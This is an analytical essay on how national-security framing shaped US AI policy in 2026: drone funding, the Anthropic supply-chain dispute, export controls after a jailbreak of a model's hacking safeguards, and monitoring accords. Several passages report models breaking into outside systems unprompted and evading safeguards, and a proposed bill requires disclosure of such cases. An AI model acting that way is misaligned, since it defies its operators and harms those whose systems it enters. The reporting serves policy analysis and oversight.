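By September, Marks was also citing the war with Iran. He said an adversary could use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship, and that the United States was "on the losing end" of that exchange, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

This is threat-based framing, but with better evidence than most. Journalists and independent analysts can see what drones do in Ukraine, and Marks said his account of Rubicon came from open sources. Outsiders can't check the remedy, though, because Marks declined to describe the programs at stake. He said all of the group's systems are classified.

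The evidence also supports cheap drones more than it supports AI. Marks lists generous funding, centralized buying, new tactics and trained operators among Rubicon's strengths. Because the unit still depends on people, its success is a stronger reason to buy drones and organize them well than to spend tens of billions of dollars on machines that need no operator. Jamming is a good argument for autonomy because it cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but Marks did not make that argument in his written statement.

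Other officials described the danger differently. In his budget testimony to Senate appropriators, Hegseth (2026) wrote about China's "historic military buildup", but his section on AI is about slow purchasing and bureaucratic obstacles and does not mention any rival's AI. The Pentagon's Emil Michael did discuss a rival's AI at a Senate hearing on May 19, which The Cipher Brief covered in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He said Chinese developers were cheaply copying American models and removing their safeguards, so that people could use them as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. "So the threat is real," he said. He also said that the United States was six to twelve months ahead in AI and that its lead had recently grown by a few months. He was therefore warning that the United States could lose its lead, whereas Marks said that American forces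 were already losing on cost.

### Four committees, one objection

In each chamber of Congress, an armed services committee writes defense policy and authorizes spending, and an appropriations committee provides the money. By August three of these four committees had published their bills, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). All three accepted the administration's total of about $1.1 trillion for the base budget, and none took up the $350 billion.

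The House Armed Services Committee rejected a Democratic proposal to cut $150 billion from the $1.15 trillion defense policy bill, Defense Daily reported. The full House then passed the bill 216 to 212, nearly along party lines (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG $1 billion, the amount in the base request.

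Democrats mostly attacked the administration's priorities and didn't deny that there was a threat. House Appropriations Committee Democrats complained that Republicans were adding $234 billion for defense while cutting domestic programs by almost $13 billion. They wanted money for Ukraine and objected to "useless Trump battleships". At the May hearing Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, accepted "the strategic importance of winning" the AI race, but asked why the administration was then letting China buy advanced Nvidia chips and picking a fight with Anthropic, whose models the armed services used.

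Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the hearing, asked whether the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with DAWG's growth. Michael agreed that Directive 3000.09 needed updating, but he cited what adversaries could do and what American forces had learned in Iran rather than the concern about oversight that Ernst had raised.

Legislators put some risk-based measures into their bills. The House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate committee's draft contains rules for autonomous weapons and a proposal by Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, to study whether soldiers who rely on AI lose essential skills. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate text as largely supportive of the Pentagon's AI plans and its chances of becoming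 law as uncertain.

The Senate Appropriations Committee, the last to act, recommended $1.0727 trillion, about $25 million less than the president had requested for the same accounts. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes the Pentagon's own arguments. It begins with a threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and criticizes the Pentagon for buying innovative technology too slowly and learning too little from modern battlefields.

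The senators nevertheless rejected its method of payment. They agreed that munitions, drones and defenses against drones needed more money, but wrote that progress depended on steady yearly increases and could not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone." One practical reason was that Congress often misses its budget deadline and keeps programs going with temporary bills, which do not extend reconciliation money. Another was that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after getting them. The statement describes almost $92 billion as an addition to the 2027 request, but the committee's total hardly differs from that request. The figure may instead be the increase over 2026, which Defense One puts at $91 billion.

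On the 1998 account of securitization, Congress accepted much of the threat claim but declined the unusual measure. A hawkish senator could think DAWG needed more money and still vote against providing it this way, so the failure to win the $53.6 billion is poor evidence that legislators disbelieved the warning.

### After the midterms

Senior Republicans had doubted the plan long before the election. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the use of reconciliation a "terrible risk". MeriTalk reported that top Republicans were skeptical, including Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee. Over the summer Republicans worked on a smaller bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but most of that was for the war with Iran, particularly to replace munitions used in the war.

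Marks said in September that he didn't know whether DAWG would get its money, and that the group would lose momentum if it got nothing. In mid-October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Three weeks later Democrats won both houses of Congress. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill would now probably not pass. The Democrat expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee was already talking about capping defense spending at $1 trillion. Republicans keep their majorities until January and could in principle pass a bill before then, but they have been short of votes for months.

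If they don't, DAWG is left with about $1 billion, which would still be more than four times its 2026 budget.

Michael has said that without the reconciliation money, the Pentagon could instead give up some of its "exquisite" weapons, meaning the most advanced and expensive ones, to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* quotes him asking how many of them "are we willing to sacrifice". Such a trade would be strong evidence that the Pentagon's leaders believe what they say about drones, because it would mean giving up aircraft or ships that its own officers want. A request for extra money is weaker evidence because it requires no such sacrifice.

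### A new command without start-up money

Hegseth also wanted an organization to run these weapons. In April he told the House Armed Services Committee about plans for a new autonomous warfare command. When DefenseScoop (2026) asked whether he meant the one that the military's Southern Command had just announced for Latin America, the Pentagon did not clarify. At the end of September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for all the armed forces. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, that the money to start it was supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, counts changes to drone buying among seven recent Pentagon initiatives. He finds that some have support from both parties but all face a long process.

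The Senate Armed Services Committee made a similar proposal before Hegseth's announcement. Its June bill would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the proposal followed years of debate about how to centralize drone operations. Congressional officials also said that Ukraine's creation of a separate drone branch had influenced them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

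Authorizing the command costs Congress much less than providing $53.6 billion, which probably explains why the command got further than the funding request. The command could still matter more in the long run, because a four-star commander would argue for autonomous weapons in every later budget.

### Was it the language or the wars?

Nobody can tell from these events alone how much the threat language achieved. Officials used it while Russia and Ukraine were showing every day what drones could do, and both the language and the war gave reasons for the same purchases. But the timing gives some clues.

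Since its 2018 strategy, the Pentagon has warned every year that rivals might overtake it in military AI. That repeated warning can't by itself explain why officials suddenly asked for four times as much money in 2027. The war in Ukraine is a better explanation, because armies there came to depend on drones during those years.

The war with Iran explains less than officials' later remarks suggest. According to Defense One, the White House had already decided to seek money for munitions through reconciliation when the war began on February 28, so the larger budget plan was probably already in place. Testifying a week later, Marks cited Russia's drone unit and did not mention Iran. The war gave him a new argument by September, but it also used up munitions that Congress had to replace, and replacing them competed with DAWG for the same money.

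DAWG's own budget request offers a rough comparison. Officials used the same threat language to justify both parts, but House appropriators granted the $1 billion in the base budget in full, while none of the first three committees took up the $53.6 billion requested outside it. The language therefore can't explain the difference. The cause must be either the size of the second sum or the route used to request it, and the Senate committee's objections point to the route.

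Legislators also add money the Pentagon has not requested. The administration wanted to cut funding for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, and the two House committees responded by raising Army aircraft procurement 27 and 47 percent above the request. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists perceived threats as only one source of disagreement over weapons funding, along with strategy, military requirements and program performance.

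To isolate the effect of threat language, a researcher would need to compare programs that have similar costs, funding routes and battlefield records but that officials justified differently. With enough budget lines over enough years, the researcher could classify the language in each program's testimony and compare the share of each funding request that Congress granted. This comparison could still understate the effect if officials use the strongest language for the programs they expect to have trouble selling.

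An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could give congressional staff the same description of a drone program, including its price and facts about Ukraine, and add a passage about China overtaking the United States to a randomly chosen half of the copies. If support differed between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the passage would be the cause.

### Six uses of military AI

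Researchers know more about the public. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from inventing a prediction to suit the results. Respondents rated six uses of military AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much people leave to the machine:

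| | AI supports decisions | A person stays in the loop | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

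People supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones, and their support fell as the machine took over more of the decision. In all nine countries, the least popular use was a system that kills without human intervention. Jungherr and colleagues describe public opinion as conditionally permissive, because most of the unease was about that one use. This is awkward for DAWG, whose mission is closer to that use than most of the Pentagon's AI work is.

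The researchers also found that the strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, for instance by helping the economy or crisis management, followed by a hawkish attitude to military force. People who thought it morally wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept the fully autonomous weapon, but that belief made little difference to support for the six uses taken together. In Europe, support was higher among people who distrusted Russia, as one would expect if fear of a rival drives opinion. In Britain and the United States, however, support was higher among people who trusted the United States, which looks more like confidence than fear.

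People who worried about AI's risks were more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The survey asked whether AI was likely to cause mass unemployment, take away people's control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters or, if unchecked, threaten humanity's existence. The researchers suggest that some people follow "a logic of strategic necessity", in which the danger of a technology is a reason for their own army to have it.

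If that is right, campaigners who warn about AI could be helping the Pentagon without meaning to, but the survey doesn't establish it. None of the four questions about risk mentions a rival or a war, and someone could get a high score mainly by worrying about jobs. Worry about AI and support for its military use could also go together because people who consider AI very powerful expect it to be both more dangerous and more useful in battle. Some respondents also tend to give high answers to whatever a survey asks, which can make unrelated opinions appear related. And because the survey measured opinions only once, it can't show how growing worry would affect support for military AI.

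### Safety first, when nobody mentions a rival

Public preferences looked different in an experiment on regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature changes people's choices. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

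When people chose between two proposals, they picked those that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features, and it was about the same whether the proposals concerned workplaces, policing or warfare. Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly, while in China the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

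Americans and Chinese also differed from most of the others on international rules, which respondents in five countries preferred to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with the two countries being the leading AI powers. That is consistent with rivalry affecting public opinion, but two countries are too few to show that it does.

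The American result is at odds with Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk, but it doesn't show that Americans would reject his argument if they heard it. Respondents in the experiment read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before choosing. None were told that China would win if the United States put safety first, which is the argument officials make against a slowdown. Respondents with high incomes, more education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Most legislators and their advisers belong to that group, so they may be easier to persuade than the average voter.

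The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't fill this gap, because none of their headlines was about a race with a rival. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer in a 2018 survey of Americans, in which some respondents read a nationalist message about competition with China and others read a warning about an arms race. The survey predates ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so someone would have to repeat the experiment to learn how Americans react to those messages now.

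## Has the framing won governments new powers over AI?

In March 2025, a week after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht disputed the assumption that national security agencies would soon take charge of AI. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* argued that the United States had securitized AI only slightly and did not have to go further, and that people who called the process inevitable might bring it about. Leicht used "securitized" more loosely than the 1998 theory does. For him, AI becomes more securitized whenever decisions about developing or releasing it move from companies and civilian officials to the security agencies, whether or not anyone has declared a threat to survival.

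Leicht's evidence was good at the time. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Leicht also thought this might last, because private investors were already paying for progress and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to stay out. He conceded that an external shock could outweigh all that.

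Leicht thought the prediction might come true anyway, because several groups had reasons to make it. Leading developers could use close ties with the government to shut out newer competitors. Defense firms could win contracts, and safety campaigners could hope that Republicans would regulate a strategic technology more readily than a commercial one. Others would then rewrite their proposals to suit the policy they expected. He feared that officials would answer expert critics by citing secret information, and that nobody would be able to undo the change.

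Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking came as a shock. That summer, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of AI to "digital nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials used several kinds of power over AI companies during the year. Unlike the money for drones, none of these required a new vote in Congress.

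### A supplier as a security risk

The first dispute began before Mythos. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes", and in March it labeled the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the department's AI work, said the department had applied the label under two different laws.

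Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk went beyond the ordinary procurement decision to reject a seller's terms and buy elsewhere, because it also affected other companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that firms using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The main procurement statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had openly stated two restrictions, which gave the military a good reason to buy from someone else but are hard to describe as sabotage. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the designation "legally dubious".

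Michael's best argument was that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, which he told reporters would have been a mistake whichever company built it. But the remedy is to buy from several suppliers, which the department has since done, and that doesn't require banning the first one.

In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that breaks and protects codes, had kept using Mythos throughout. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. One former official said giving it up would be "unilateral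 disarmament", the same phrase the Pentagon's AI chief later used against a slowdown.

Outsiders knew what Anthropic had refused to allow, but not whether its models posed any technical danger inside a weapon. The best available clue is that the NSA used the models to look for vulnerabilities in military networks, which officials would be unlikely to do if they seriously feared that the company would tamper with them. The government could still consistently use the models this way and consider them dangerous in weapons, because a model that refuses a task during a search for bugs wastes some time, while one that refuses in combat could get people killed.

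Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Michael said in September that a federal court in northern California had ruled on the designation made under one of the two laws. He complained that Anthropic had shopped for a friendly court, which suggests that the department lost. The federal appeals court in Washington had not suspended the designation made under the other law, so the company was still officially a supply chain risk. The department had used procurement law in an exceptional way, and the company could challenge that before a judge as usual.

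### Thirty days with the government

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on access to new models before their release. He had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 with technology executives present, but canceled the event. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns about the effect on the industry, according to NOTUS. The requested access period fell from 90 days in the earlier draft to 30 in the final order, as reported in Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In this case, fear of falling behind China was an argument against giving the government more authority.

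The text of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
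4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure first.

Trump issued the order under his general authority to direct federal agencies. It puts no duty on developers, and one clause says that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The order addresses the danger of cyberattack and does not mention loss of control.

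There are good reasons to classify the tests, since developers could train their models to score well on published ones and attackers could learn from them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model crossed the threshold or whether the NSA treats all developers alike.

As written, the order was an ordinary measure, but some critics did not take it at face value. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that it continued the administration's habit of relying on broad discretion and bypassing normal rulemaking. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a mostly pro-technology think tank, describes it as an involuntary licensing system presented as voluntary. The text alone gave little support to these criticisms, but better evidence for them emerged before the end of the month.

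### Eighteen days in June

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. The company had tested it with the government and received approval to release it, a person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald. Three days later the Commerce Department made the company withdraw it. Rasser and Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) give most of the dates below:

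| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license before any foreign person may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| June 18 | Four House members, two from each party, ask Commerce to explain itself |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce allows a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5; OpenAI restricts the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration |
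| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls, and both models are back by July 1 |

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, who had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the flaw.

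Sacks and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials first asked it to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. According to a later Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Anthropic said that in one case the bypass had also led the model to generate code.

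The public could check almost none of this while the models were offline. Anthropic published a description of the evidence and the government published nothing, so most people had only the accused company's account. Other explanations spread. The Council on Foreign Relations reports one theory that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and another that the order was a way to continue the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged the second theory by publicly celebrating the order.

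### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license and doesn't require the public notice and comment that a new rule would. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

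The legal difficulty is that nobody shipped anything. A user abroad types a question, and an answer comes back from a server in the United States. The regulations do treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably qualify. But users of Fable never see the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that using the model counts as a release:

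- Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.
- The rule on releases inside the United States excludes compiled software, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.
- One provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

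The government would probably reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation, so enough access amounts to a transfer. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distillation. But it justifies limits on mass querying from China better than a ban on every foreign customer. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which it would probably not have needed to do if the law already covered such access.

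The Legion LegalTech lawsuit was only a week old when Commerce lifted the controls, so the court had little time to settle any of this. Congress mostly asked questions. In their letter, the four House members asked for the legal authority, technical evaluations and review process behind the restrictions, and the criteria for ending them (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

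Of the measures taken in 2026, this one comes closest to what the theory calls an extraordinary measure. Officials bypassed the usual procedures and gave their reasons in secret, and within hours people all over the world had lost a commercial product. It differs from the textbook case because no one had to persuade an audience first. Congress had already accepted the argument for controlling dangerous technology when it passed the 2018 law, and officials relied on that agreement, which fits Hansen's point about securitizations that have become institutions. The lawyers' question about the word "export" is partly a question about whether Congress had agreed to anything like this in 2018.

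### The case for speed and secrecy

If the jailbreak was as bad as Sacks said, the government was right to act quickly and say little. A public hearing would have given attackers weeks to use the technique, and a full explanation would have revealed how it worked. Aviation regulators likewise ground a type of aircraft before they know why one crashed. Even critics partly agree. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. The senators behind the August letter acknowledged that officials may have been responding to real security concerns.

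These arguments justify keeping the technique secret until the flaw is fixed. They are a much weaker case for hiding the legal authority or the standard a model has to meet, since neither would help a hacker and a company can't meet a standard it hasn't seen. Anthropic complained that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every developer would have to stop releasing new ones, because no safeguard in the industry is perfect. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) agrees that it is not currently possible to build a model nobody can jailbreak.

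The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It covered only foreigners, though American criminals can use a jailbreak just as well. It removed the danger only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and had to shut everyone out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which could mean that officials thought Fable was more dangerous, or that they cared who had made it.

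### How voluntary is the voluntary system?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The company said it was doing so at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". It released the model more broadly only after the administration gave its approval in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the program is voluntary in name only, because developers now know what may happen if they refuse.

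The terms on which Commerce ended the June controls support this reading. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Thomas and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's commitment covers models that do not exist yet and goes beyond anything in the June 2 order.

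In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the order had called for but did not publish it. Officials told executives they would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The biological tests went beyond the order, which had covered only hacking. The review exempts open models, whose code anyone can customize, and these include many Chinese models. An executive whose company was briefed on the policy said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption has a practical reason, which is that Washington can't order a Chinese developer to delay a release, but it makes the system strictest for the companies the government can most easily reach.

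The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether it stops American developers from sharing models with other governments. A restriction on sharing would matter to Britain, because its AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent and had helped to test Fable before its release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile and harmful to international work on AI safety.

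"Licensing" is probably too strong a word for this, since a licensing law would let the government punish any developer who released a model without permission. Instead, the government asks developers to wait, and the penalty for refusing is uncertain. The practical difference may be small for a company planning a release. Relying on requests greatly reduces the role of courts, though, because a judge can review the refusal of a license but has little to review when a company agrees to wait.

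### A new name and a moral promise

The administration took a softer line on September 29, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems. Trump signed an order directing the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces, and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order changes official vocabulary but gives no agency any power over models. It also makes it harder to discuss the danger of AI far more capable than people, which campaigners call "superintelligence", because officials who follow the order will use nearly the same word for simple AI such as mail-sorting software.

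The same day, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, which he called "morally binding". It has no legal force. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes four layers of control that companies are supposed to adopt:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and use, so that they do not help with chemical or biological weapons or hack into systems in unintended ways
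- a separate internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

This list comes closer to describing loss of control than the June order did, because a model that breaks into a system nobody told it to enter is acting against its operators' intentions. The government had softened its demands even as the dangers grew. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditors' findings, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether companies keep the promise. Outsiders got a new reason to check on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

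Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Self-regulation is the opposite of an extraordinary measure. In the theory's terms, the accord is an attempt at desecuritization, since it leaves a dangerous technology to company boards and auditors.

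### The NSA's request

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement on December 5, but said they had told the government first, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

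No legal order has been reported. The agency has asked for this kind of restraint before, and in 1981 a study group of American academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publishing them. A request is easier than a formal ban on publication, which would be hard to defend under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was in June. Banks and governments need time to replace a broken code, and an attacker who learns of the weakness first can read whatever the code protects. The companies have not named the algorithms, so the public can't check the details, but Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is genuine. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries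 will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese researchers find the same weaknesses next spring, the defenders would have lost several months to a pause.

The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and a weakness known only to a small team that works with the agency would help with the codebreaking. This is a reason to ask who decides when the findings become public, but it does not show that the request was wrong.

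The companies responded on December 5 by describing restrictions of their own, and they did not promise to stop. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the licensing argument, because after what happened in June one might expect them to obey any request from a security agency. They may have agreed to more in private.

### Did the prophecy fulfill itself?

By Leicht's own measure, the United States securitized AI considerably in 2026. The director of the NSA now decides which models the government should see first, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can have a model withdrawn in an evening. But the change affects only the release of models. Private investors still pay for their development, and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, which is hard to imagine a nationalized weapons program doing.

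The political obstacles he described were also real. Sacks and the industry got the first draft of the June order stopped and the period of access cut by two thirds. But they did not prevent the June 12 order, which Sacks defended in public. Their coalition opposes regulation in general but apparently objected less to an emergency measure against one unpopular company.

It is much harder to say whether the prediction caused the outcome. Anthropic had spent months warning about its own model's hacking abilities, and days before the June letter Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases. Those warnings gave officials a vocabulary and a precedent. But Mythos could find serious flaws in software, and the NSA valued it for that reason. This looks more like the external shock that Leicht allowed for than a self-fulfilling prophecy. His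 mechanism requires that officials acted because they expected AI to become a security matter, and no one has produced a memo or a witness showing that they did.

Leicht's fear that the change would be irreversible has proved least accurate so far. The Commerce Department reversed itself in 18 days and the Air Force in about a month. But the next commerce secretary could still use the legal theory behind the June letter. Leicht was most accurate about secrecy. The tests are classified, the framework is unpublished, and members of Congress had to write to the Commerce Department to ask what technical evaluations were behind the June order.

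### A bill with deadlines

Most of the critics want Congress to give the government some of these powers openly. Rasser proposes an agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency authority and safeguards against industry capture. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Either proposal would probably give the executive branch more legal authority over AI than it has today, but less freedom in how to use it.

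In October two senators introduced a narrower bill. Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, want the Pentagon to keep watch on the companies that sell it frontier AI. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations. The companies would then have to:

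- disclose who has access to their models' weights and training
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behavior by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted on their own without being prompted
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate

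The bill's sponsors give different reasons for the same reporting rules. Banks cites adversaries who steal American technology and the need to preserve the country's advantage in AI. Gillibrand warns that deploying powerful AI without guardrails could have catastrophic consequences for national security. The bill does not depend on an emergency, and opponents can amend it or vote it down. It would also require companies to tell the Pentagon about models that act against instructions, a danger the department's own strategies have never listed.

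The reports would go to the Pentagon and not to the public, and the bill would not let anyone block a release. Because it works through contracts, it might not cover a developer that no longer sells to the department, which could include Anthropic. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

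## Does a national security framing help or hinder regulation and agreements between rivals?

Senators Banks and Gillibrand are relying on a national security argument to get a set of reporting rules through Congress. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied the harder task of persuading rival great powers to act together against a danger to everyone, and concluded that a national security framing usually hinders it. The disagreement arises partly because a "national security threat" can mean either a rival country that may get ahead or a technology that may harm the nation no matter who builds it. Fear of a rival has mostly hindered regulation and agreements, while fear of the technology has sometimes led to them.

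### Ten attempts to protect humanity

In a dissertation defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023), Sears examined why states so rarely take drastic action against dangers to the whole species. He applied the idea of macrosecuritization to warnings about humanity's survival, which only the great powers can act on because there is no world government. According to the dissertation's abstract, included in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the outcome depends mainly on whether those powers reach a consensus or remain rivals.

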